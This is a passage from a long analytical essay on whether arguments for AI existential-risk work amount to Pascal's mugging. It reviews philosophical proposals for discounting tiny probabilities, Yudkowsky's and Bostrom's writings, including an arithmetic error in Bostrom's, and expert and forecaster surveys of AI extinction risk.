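Thresholds may still be useful, since people have to ignore some things. But a critic who calls the risk from AI too small to count needs to measure the total risk.

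### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every rule for avoiding absurd gambles has odd results, not just rules that set a probability threshold.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask you to imagine that you are on your deathbed, holding a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

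You can respond to the devil in three ways, all unpleasant:

- Take every trade. You then give up a sure good, however great, for a practically nonexistent chance of something greater. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
- Refuse at some point. You then turn down an improvement of any size, even a trillionfold, to avoid a minute drop in probability. They call this timid.
- Agree that each ticket is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end somewhere better than it began.

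Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. A threshold is timid, and it behaves oddly in the story. Somebody using Buffon's threshold would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next one whatever the devil offered. By then she would have exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. With Monton's threshold she would accept about 35,000 trades. A threshold rules out the last and most foolish gambles but makes her no more cautious about the earlier ones.

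A smoother alternative is to lower small estimates because they tend to be too high, as Russell (2022) explains in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose you are as likely to overestimate a probability by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by the same factor. If the true probability is 10^−15, your guesses might be 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14, which average almost four times the true value. In one of Russell's examples, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, which is enough to make him refuse a mugger who promises a hundredfold return, but not one who promises a thousandfold return. And if Pascal's estimate is surprisingly low, he should raise it by the same method, so he ends up trusting the muggers who look most dishonest.

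The critic therefore can't appeal to an agreed rule that small chances don't count, and a defender of the stakes argument can't treat expected value as beyond question. But people can decide whether to worry about a 10 percent risk without settling the paradox. The devil needs about 2,300 trades to bring the probability down to 10 percent, and the worst results come much later.

### Muggers who cancel out

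Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to show that Pascal can refuse the mugger without giving up expected value reasoning. They continue Bostrom's dialogue by adding a stranger who asks about the mugger's friends. One of these friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing to pay. Pascal had left out this possibility only because nobody had mentioned it. Once he includes it, refusing looks as promising as paying, so he has no reason to hand over his wallet.

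Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of answer because even a slight imbalance in the mugger's favour would be enough to justify paying. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's promise creates no such imbalance. Someone with such vast powers would have little need for a wallet, so asking for one makes it less likely that he has them. In their view, Pascal has no reason to give either side more weight, though they accept that if he did, perhaps he should pay.

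On this view, a small probability alone doesn't justify ignoring something. The mugger might be about to knock Pascal out, though the chance that he does so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny. Pascal should still step back, because doing so lowers all of those chances without creating matching chances of being hit elsewhere. This also addresses the splitting problem, since dividing a danger into smaller parts doesn't create an opposite danger to offset it.

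For AI, the matching possibility would be that humanity dies because somebody took precautions. Safety research might make AI more powerful sooner, for example, or a delay might leave us without the system that would have stopped a pandemic. But the two possibilities cancel completely only if they are equally likely. Suppose a precaution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 1,250 chance of causing it. Most of the benefit cancels, but the precaution still reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 5,000.

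The condition seems most plausible for effects so remote that nobody can tell whether an action makes them more or less likely. Hiller and Hasan themselves think that some of the tiny long-term risks other philosophers discuss do cancel. The condition is much less plausible for a precaution such as testing, before putting an AI in charge of a power grid, whether it will accept being switched off. Such a test could do harm, but it would be strange to think it as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Cohen assumes such a balance when he says the opposite stories about AI are "just as plausible", and he would need to defend that claim for each precaution. The condition also doesn't depend on the size of the baseline risk, since a precaution as likely to kill us as to save us would be worthless even if that risk were 50 percent.

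### One in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis points out that careful people already take precautions against very unlikely events. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flying hours, yet airlines fit more than one engine, train pilots in simulators to land without one, and have them plan before each flight for a failure on take-off. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of standing, but inspectors still check them, and these checks are not generally considered a response to a Pascal's mugging.

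Lewis concludes that a risk of one in a million or more is not Pascalian. He means this as a cautious limit and leaves open how far below it a risk becomes Pascalian, though he thinks 10^−10 could reasonably count. He is partly answering people who say they put the risk from AI at only 1 in 1,000, so working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replies that a lower risk makes the work proportionally less valuable, which is no reason to dismiss it outright.

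The comparison is flawed because planes fly all the time. If one flight in a million crashed, ten million flights would bring about ten crashes, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. An airline that buys a second engine is therefore preventing deaths that are almost certain to occur somewhere. It also knows the failure rate, because engines have failed before. Extinction can happen only once, so there are no previous cases to count.

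*Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises a similar objection to the seatbelt example that the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill use to defend acting on small chances. A seatbelt is very unlikely to save your life on any one drive, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100. People who buckle up may be following a policy to reduce that larger risk. If so, the habit does not show that they should make sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of something enormous.

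Lewis partly anticipates this. He notes that crossing the road once without looking is a tiny risk but doing so for a lifetime is not, and suggests that a risk should count if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up puts it at one in a million or higher. His best example is asteroids. The chance of a collision that could destroy civilisation is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century, yet most people are glad that someone is watching for one. Repetition can't explain why people take this risk seriously, but measurement might. Astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, whereas no comparable observation can show how close a dangerous AI is.

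Lewis has shown that a low probability alone doesn't make a precaution foolish, but not that a one-off risk of one in a million deserves much effort when the figure is a guess. People who put the risk from AI at 1 percent don't need the second claim, because drivers wear seatbelts against a lifetime risk of about 1 percent.

### What Yudkowsky leaves out

Yudkowsky is stricter than Lewis. In the LessWrong discussion of his remarks about Fermi, he wrote that chasing a huge prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 is a bad way to plan a life, because it will almost certainly end in failure. He added that he is "usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1%" from his calculations. The words "one-time" matter because someone who takes a 0.1 percent risk every day has a 31 percent chance of suffering the harm at least once within a year.

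Yudkowsky considers 10 percent much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on AI and be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side". Someone who reasons this way can't defend work on AI by saying that even a tiny risk is worth addressing. In a comment under *People neglect small probability events*, he tells his colleagues never to give that answer, partly because it sounds like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability. He thought the risk was at least 5 percent.

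Ignoring a risk is different from calling it Pascalian. Yudkowsky reserves that word for probabilities too small for anyone to assert meaningfully, and says that even a named person's chance of winning the lottery doesn't qualify. His 0.1 percent cutoff is a working habit for someone with limited time. It would be a poor rule for a government, which can investigate dangers that one person has to leave aside.

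The table applies the proposed cut-offs to four figures for the baseline risk from AI. Ten percent is a common estimate among people who work on AI safety, 1 percent is Brennan's guess, 0.38 percent is the median forecast from a group of forecasters with strong records, and 0.01 percent represents the view of a firmer sceptic. Each figure is for the whole risk, not the risk per day or hour. The chance that one person's work averts the catastrophe is smaller, and could fall below a cut-off that the baseline risk exceeds. Lewis's cut-off is the level at which he thinks the charge of Pascal's mugging stops applying, so a risk below it can't automatically be ignored.

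| Proposed by | Cut-off | 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.38 percent | 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | keep | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Yudkowsky (personal habit) | 1 in 1,000 | keep | keep | keep | ignore |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | keep | keep | keep | exactly on the line |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Lewis | 1 in 1,000,000 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
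| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | keep | keep | keep | keep |

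## What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other proponents wrote about tiny probabilities

A 10 percent risk is above all of those cut-offs. But someone who believes the risk is 10 percent can still make an argument for action that would work equally well if the risk were one in a quadrillion. That argument would deserve the comparison with Pascal whatever its author thought the odds were, so it matters what people who worry about AI have written. Yudkowsky repeatedly rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, though with a reservation. Bostrom published a famous argument of this kind, with many hedges.

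### Yudkowsky's complaint of 2009

In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) recalls talking over lunch about the value of an infinite future, if physics allows one. Somebody asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thought the questioner had heard a large payoff and assumed the odds were small. In his view, the wager fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and because of the many-gods objection. Someone who objects only to the size of the payoff hasn't checked whether the odds are small.

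His examples were infinite physics and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He thought both deserved a substantial probability before anyone considered the payoff. A reader replied that sceptics of cryonics often have a point, because an advocate who promises a thousand extra years of life without estimating the chance of getting them is arguing from the payoff alone. That seems fair, and the same objection applies to somebody who talks only about how bad extinction would be.

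People kept making the comparison, and Yudkowsky eventually wrote three times in capitals that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's wager. One critic answered that Pascal had started with a probability of one half. Yudkowsky agreed that the wager would make far more sense if God's existence were that likely. He said people call it a fallacy because Pascal or his successors went on to claim that it would also work at much lower odds.

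By that standard, an argument is Pascalian if shrinking the probability never changes its conclusion.

### The disavowal of 2013

In a 2013 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky applied his view to existential risk, meaning human extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning," he wrote. He argued that nobody should need it. With nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology, AI and other powerful technologies on the way, anyone whose project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world should be able to find another with a larger chance of an equally huge effect.

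Yudkowsky also rejected a more modest-sounding version, in which everyone who seems able to avert a disaster says they are probably deluded but acts anyway because so much is at stake, and on average the worlds in danger get saved. He doubted that people work like this. He argued that if Leo Szilard, who also designed refrigerators, had really given nuclear chain reactions only a tiny chance of mattering, he would have worked on better refrigerators instead. If Szilard had called the chance tiny but worked on chain reactions anyway, he would not have believed what he was saying, which Yudkowsky considered a worrying trait in someone who deals with nuclear weapons.

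Yudkowsky qualified his disavowal in the same paragraph. He wrote that nobody can justify balancing a minute chance of lowering existential risk against work that contributes nothing to a happy civilisation among the galaxies. He seems to mean that even a minute reduction in existential risk outranks any ordinary good work, which is the stakes argument. He adds only that there is no need to keep track of such reductions when larger ones should be available. So his disavowal depends on the empirical claim that people can find medium-sized chances of reducing the risk.

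That claim could turn out to be false. By 2022 Yudkowsky had become so pessimistic about AI that he was urging people to improve humanity's odds of survival however low they were. A commenter responded that the comparison with Pascal's mugging was wrong when critics based it on extinction being unlikely, but right if the chance of preventing extinction was as small as Yudkowsky now suggested. Asked for a number, the commenter said around 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was still above 1 percent. Under Yudkowsky's own rule of 2013, people facing odds much lower than that should look for something else to do. If they find nothing better and carry on because of the stakes, the charge of Pascal's mugging applies to them.

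### Why he regretted the name

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a May 2013 post, Yudkowsky complained that people now used "Pascal's mugging" to describe feeling mugged by a high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the probability was supposed to be low. He said this was "enough to make me regret having ever invented the term".

Yudkowsky's original puzzle was much narrower, because it needs payoffs that grow faster than the prior shrinks. About 266 extra bits in a hypothesis lower its prior enough to offset a payoff of roughly 10^80, the number of atoms within range of our telescopes, but no such penalty can offset a payoff of 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's dialogue missed the problem because its mugger offers only a quintillion happy days, and he was quite willing to put the odds of a stranger having magic powers below one in a quintillion.

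In the same post, Yudkowsky argues against escaping the mugging simply by giving every claim about enormous numbers of lives a probability so tiny that it more than cancels out the number. Someone who did this would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared.

On Yudkowsky's strict definition, no argument about the physical universe as we know it could be a Pascal's mugging. That rules out even an argument for spending the world's savings on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of filling the galaxies with happy people, though most people would still feel that something had gone wrong in it. Yudkowsky can fairly say that critics have changed the meaning of his term, but the wider meaning describes a real worry.

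### Eighty, eighty, forty and thirty

A critic on LessWrong accused Yudkowsky's own institute of raising money with the argument he rejected. According to this critic, a conference talk had made the case for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by multiplying a 1 in 2,000 chance by 7 billion lives. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to renounce the argument if it relied on a probability of saving the world no higher than 1 in 2,000. He said he does not take on long-term projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small.

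The chain he found in the talk was this:

- Somebody eventually builds AI: 80 percent.
- AI without safeguards kills us: 80 percent.
- People manage to create the safeguards: 40 percent.
- Current work is the reason they manage it: 30 percent.

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768

The speaker gave the result as 7 percent, and Yudkowsky could find no slide with 1 in 2,000 on it. Yudkowsky did not necessarily agree with the 7 percent, but he said that it was not a Pascal's wager on its face. He pointed out that sane people act on a 7 percent chance of a large payoff whenever they start an internet company.

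The 7 percent is the probability that MIRI makes the difference, and it is very generous, almost entirely because of the last step. Yudkowsky thought 30 percent was arguably too low, because even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, that person would probably owe something to MIRI's work. The critic answered that this isn't enough, because the calculation requires that humanity would die without MIRI and survive with it.

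The critic is right that MIRI would have influenced the outcome without making the difference if another group would have done the same work a few years later and still in time. Cutting the last figure from 30 percent to 0.2 percent brings the whole product down to about 1 in 2,000, the critic's original figure. But then the dispute is about the size of one number in the chain. The speaker may have overestimated what the institute could do, as company founders tend to, without arguing that the number didn't matter.

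Yudkowsky also complained that the talk's figure of 7 billion lives was far too low, because the value of reducing existential risk comes from the galaxies that humanity might one day fill. (The speaker had also mentioned future generations.) So Yudkowsky had no objection to astronomical stakes when comparing causes. He differs from Pascal's mugger in that he named odds at which he would give up the argument.

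### Bostrom's two sums

Bostrom named no such odds when he set out the stakes argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), and he did not think the danger itself was remote. He described estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the subject, but warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. He cited an informal poll in which the median expert gave a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100, and the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5 percent over a century.

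Bostrom even gives a reason to distrust very small estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

Then he turns to the stakes. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−8:

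10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million lives, or in his words a hundred times the value of a million, and the arithmetic is right. His second sum supposes that our descendants spread through space and live as software, which gives him an estimate of 10^52 lives. He allows this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct and reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−20:

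10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom, however, gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is only 10^20. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who tried to reproduce the calculation asked what they were missing. Another checked it and agreed that Bostrom's figure was too low by "a minor factor of ten billion". Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) contains the same error and also overstates the first result, giving it as ten times the value of a billion lives instead of a tenth.

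"One might consequently argue", Bostrom writes, that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk is worth more than certainly saving a billion lives. The mistakes described above should not change anyone's opinion of this argument, which is troubling. If a ten-billion-fold error in the answer makes no difference to the conclusion, a ten-billion-fold cut in the probability would make none either. By the test that Yudkowsky's reply suggests, the argument is therefore Pascalian.

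Bostrom qualifies his argument. His calculations assume that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up without limit. He draws from them the rule that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls it "at best" a rule of thumb. He also spends part of the paper on reasons for preventing extinction that don't depend on these calculations, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. In a footnote, he stresses that extremely small chances raise "important unresolved issues" for this kind of ethics. He doesn't discuss them there, but refers readers to his work from 2003 and from 2009, the year of his mugging dialogue. He therefore knew about the difficulty and set it aside without rejecting the argument.

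### What he said elsewhere

The footnote is the closest Bostrom comes to a disavowal in his writing on the subject from those years, and the FAQ doesn't contain one. In the FAQ, he says that funding more searches for large asteroids might do more expected good than conventional charity, even though he expects it would lower existential risk by only a tiny amount. He adds that this isn't obvious, because ordinary charity could also affect the risk, for instance by making war less likely. On whether to help people alive today instead, he says that the easy answer, to do both, may be correct.

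io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* reprints part of an interview that Bostrom gave to *The Atlantic* in 2012. The interviewer mentioned critics who would rather spend money on existing problems because many existential risks are highly improbable. Bostrom could have disputed the improbability. Instead he explained that if you count future people equally, even a very small change in the chance of a vast future tends to outweigh eliminating poverty or curing malaria. This is the stakes argument again, and he was using it to answer people who thought the probability was low.

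His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presents the danger differently. He compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb and says we can hear a faint ticking if we hold it to our ear, which would be an odd way to describe a one-in-a-quadrillion danger. In the book's last sentence, he calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". That qualification concerns whose interests count and doesn't set a minimum probability worth acting on.

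### The New Yorker's version

Many readers came across the second sum, with its 1 percent and billionth of a billionth, in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile by Khatchadourian (2015) in *The New Yorker*. Before giving the sum, Khatchadourian wrote that in Bostrom's view the consequences of extinction are near-infinitely bad "no matter how improbable extinction may be", so even the tiniest step towards preventing it is near-infinitely valuable.

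At about that time, Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that "Pascal's mugging" was a poor response to work on AI safety. When a commenter quoted the profile to him, Wiblin said he had asked Bostrom about it, and Bostrom had told him he never made the argument in this way to the journalist. Wiblin believed him because he had often seen the press distort what people say. Another commenter replied that the writer had taken the calculation directly from the 2013 paper.

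The commenter was surely right about the source. Khatchadourian gives the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is Bostrom's figure, including the ten-billion-fold mistake. But Bostrom's denial may also be true, since Khatchadourian could have copied the figure from the paper without hearing it in an interview.

The paraphrase "no matter how improbable extinction may be" distorts Bostrom's argument by making it sound as though he was defending concern about a remote danger. The tiny number in his calculation is the reduction in risk, and he combines it with a baseline risk that he thinks may well be 10 or 20 percent. But the distortion is small, because an argument that works for any reduction in risk, however tiny, also works for a risk that was tiny to begin with.

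One defender in the thread said that Bostrom had only presented the argument for consideration. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, where he concludes directly from his calculations that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

### A pint for ten lives

Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, turns Bostrom's first sum into a mugging. In a quiet pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He hands him some literature on existential risk, including Bostrom's paper, and gets him to agree that ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A secret organisation, he goes on, is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and the brewery, which also develops vaccines, needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a chance of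 one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives one in a million to the idea that this pint will stop it. The stranger then reminds him how many future lives are at stake:

10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

Pascal objects that the pint wouldn't save the whole future, because there is a 99 percent chance that humanity will die out later from some other cause. That leaves an expected benefit of a tenth of a life. The stranger says this is still worth two hundred days (it should be two thousand, by his own figure of 20,000 days in a life), and Pascal buys the drink.

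The stranger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life. Suppose he has to choose between two grocery shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put a future leader in a rash mood. Pascal wants to treat the two risks as equal and shop where he likes. But they are unlikely to be exactly equal, and the slightest difference, multiplied by ten quadrillion lives, outweighs anything he could care about in a shop.

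Balfour's dialogue is a strong objection to the claim that even the tiniest reduction in risk beats any ordinary good. Hiller and Hasan would say that Pascal has no reason to favour either shop, but he needs some such principle to leave the pub without giving up his evening, and the stakes argument doesn't supply one. The dialogue is no objection to an estimate of 10 percent for AI, because it doesn't discuss AI, and one in a quadrillion is the probability Pascal gives to a stranger's story about a brewery.

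### Bostrom in 2026

In a recent working paper, Bostrom considers probabilities at the other end of the scale. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks whether people alive now would live longer, on average, if somebody launched a superintelligent AI that might kill them all at once. He assumes that they have 40 years left without it. With it, if it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance of annihilation, launching raises life expectancy when:

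(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 percent. Bostrom also uses more complicated models, in which safety research gradually lowers the danger. He starts these with risks between 1 and 99 percent, and the best policy is often a delay of months or a few years.

The paper annoyed people who had learned from Bostrom to worry about AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position he finds in it "abhorrent". Bostrom has told critics that the simple model leaves out a great deal and is not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. Bostrom describes himself as a "fretful optimist" in an interview with *Wired*, which Christian reports in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, and says he was asking what would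 be best for people who already exist.

The gamble isn't Pascalian, though it may have other faults. At the break-even point the chance of survival is 1 in 35, and the prize is a long life for people who are already alive.

But Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the stakes argument either. He leaves future generations for later work, and he has said that he would not endorse this paper's point of view all things considered. The acceptable delay depends heavily on whether the 10^16 future lives are counted. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. By his 2013 calculation, a delay that cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, which would justify waiting more than a year and a half even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in that time. A delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting 1.6 million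 years.

### Who the charge fits

Bostrom was not the only person to make the stakes argument. In the discussion under Wiblin's post, one participant said that it made up most of the arguments they heard for working on existential risk, and that many advocates of work on AI had made it to them in person. Another thought it was in one sense the strongest argument, because so much would follow from it, though not the most robust. These are the impressions of a few forum users, but they suggest that critics in 2015 were responding to an argument people actually made.

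Another participant in that discussion described it as a fallback for answering people who think the work will almost certainly fail. The participant understood the temptation to use it but advised against doing so, and said advocates should argue that people can probably solve the problem.

If an advocate says that the risk is 10 percent and a sceptic says that it is more like one in a billion, the advocate may be tempted to reply that even one in a billion would be enough, given how many people might live in the future. An advocate who says this instead of defending the 10 percent has accepted the sceptic's number for the sake of argument and is relying on the stakes alone, so the sceptic would be right to call the argument a Pascal's mugging.

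But it is accurate only about that reply. The advocate's original argument, which uses a 10 percent probability, has not been answered. Brennan mocks the one-in-a-sextillion argument in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, but calls people "equally silly" if they use it to dismiss all work on existential risk. Lewis similarly concedes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that one should be wary of treating a 10^−20 chance of saving 10^40 lives as equivalent to saving 10^20 for certain, but denies that most people who work on AI safety are asking anyone to do so.

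Holden Karnofsky, who had cited Yudkowsky's thought experiment in his critique of the Singularity Institute, made a similar distinction. He thought scepticism about speculative estimates ruled out a charity that gave no strong arguments for its ability to make an impact and relied on a Pascal's mugging for its appeal, but not every charity that works on existential risk.

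## What surveys and forecasts say the probability is

When an advocate defends the 10 percent figure instead of falling back on the stakes, we can compare it with other informed people's estimates. Researchers have surveyed several groups of experts and forecasters, but have asked them different questions. Some asked about extinction, in which everybody or nearly everybody dies. Others asked about existential catastrophe, which also includes people surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Others asked about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, or far fewer. An estimate for one of these broader categories is only an upper limit on the risk of extinction.

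### The newest figures

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who responded wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. This result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, since someone might want to slow down because of a 40 percent risk of extinction, a 1 percent risk, or a different worry.

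The best recent source of probabilities is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. For *Wave 2* (2025), the institute surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-term forecasting competitions.

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

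| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The individual estimates behind these medians differ a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

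The 10 percent in the table includes disasters that would kill only one person in eight, so the probability of extinction should be lower. In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, experts gave a median of 20 percent for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 and 6 percent for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Reducing the 2026 panel's figures by similar factors gives a risk of extinction from AI of about 1 to 3 percent with rapid progress and 0.2 to 0.6 percent with slow progress. This conversion is rough, because the factors come from different forecasters' answers about catastrophes from all causes. But even the lowest of those figures is about 2,000 times Lewis's cut-off of one in a million.

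The definition matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts answered the same questions over several rounds (the Delphi method) and judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The study is good evidence that experts expect serious trouble, but hardly any evidence about extinction.

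The recent estimate that comes closest to measuring the risk of extinction is from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a track record. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, Metaculus users' mean estimate of the chance that humanity will be extinct or almost extinct by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

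### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough forecasts of extinction itself are four years old. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of them specialists in AI, took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams, and competed for prizes for good explanations. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute, and the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI were:

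| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent |

Narayanan and Kapoor give the spread of risk estimates for 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1 percent, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to tell apart from it on a chart.

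Some informed forecasters agree with critics who call the probability tiny. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk by 2100 below one in five million, which is under Lewis's cut-off, and a few answered exactly zero. But they were outliers even among superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260.

Both groups of participants gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. The money could only go to existential risks, so the answers do not show that participants preferred AI safety to other causes, such as malaria nets. Still, people who thought extinction by AI unlikely did not treat work to prevent it as a waste.

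*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views despite months of discussion, and that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics still ended at 0.12 percent and the concerned participants at 20 percent. Even the sceptics' figure is about 1 in 830, which most people would not ignore if it were their chance of dying in an operation.

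The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Many superforecasters doubted that AI would become very powerful within the next few decades. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent. That assumption looks much more likely to be true now, so 1 percent is probably a better guide than 0.2 percent to what the same people would say today, although only a new tournament could settle the question.

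### What AI researchers answered

The most quoted figure, 5 percent, comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading venues. Each received one of three questions at random:

- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers.
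- The chance that this happens within the next 100 years. The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent, from 655 answers.
- The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it. The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent, from 661 answers.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 to 29 percentage points, and 41 to 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In 2022, a much smaller sample gave the same medians on the two questions the survey then included.

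The third result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy us, yet it got a higher median than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by bringing a particular danger to mind.

It is also unclear how much of the 5 percent is extinction. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it deliberately broadened the question to include outcomes in which people survive but have lost everything that matters. It admits some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Saying that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of everyone dying therefore overstates the result.

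### Ord's one in ten, and other people's numbers

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, has the same ambiguity. It makes up most of the 1 in 6 probability he gives for existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* wrongly calls that total a probability of extinction. Ord's estimate is the considered judgment of one philosopher, not a survey result or the output of a formula.

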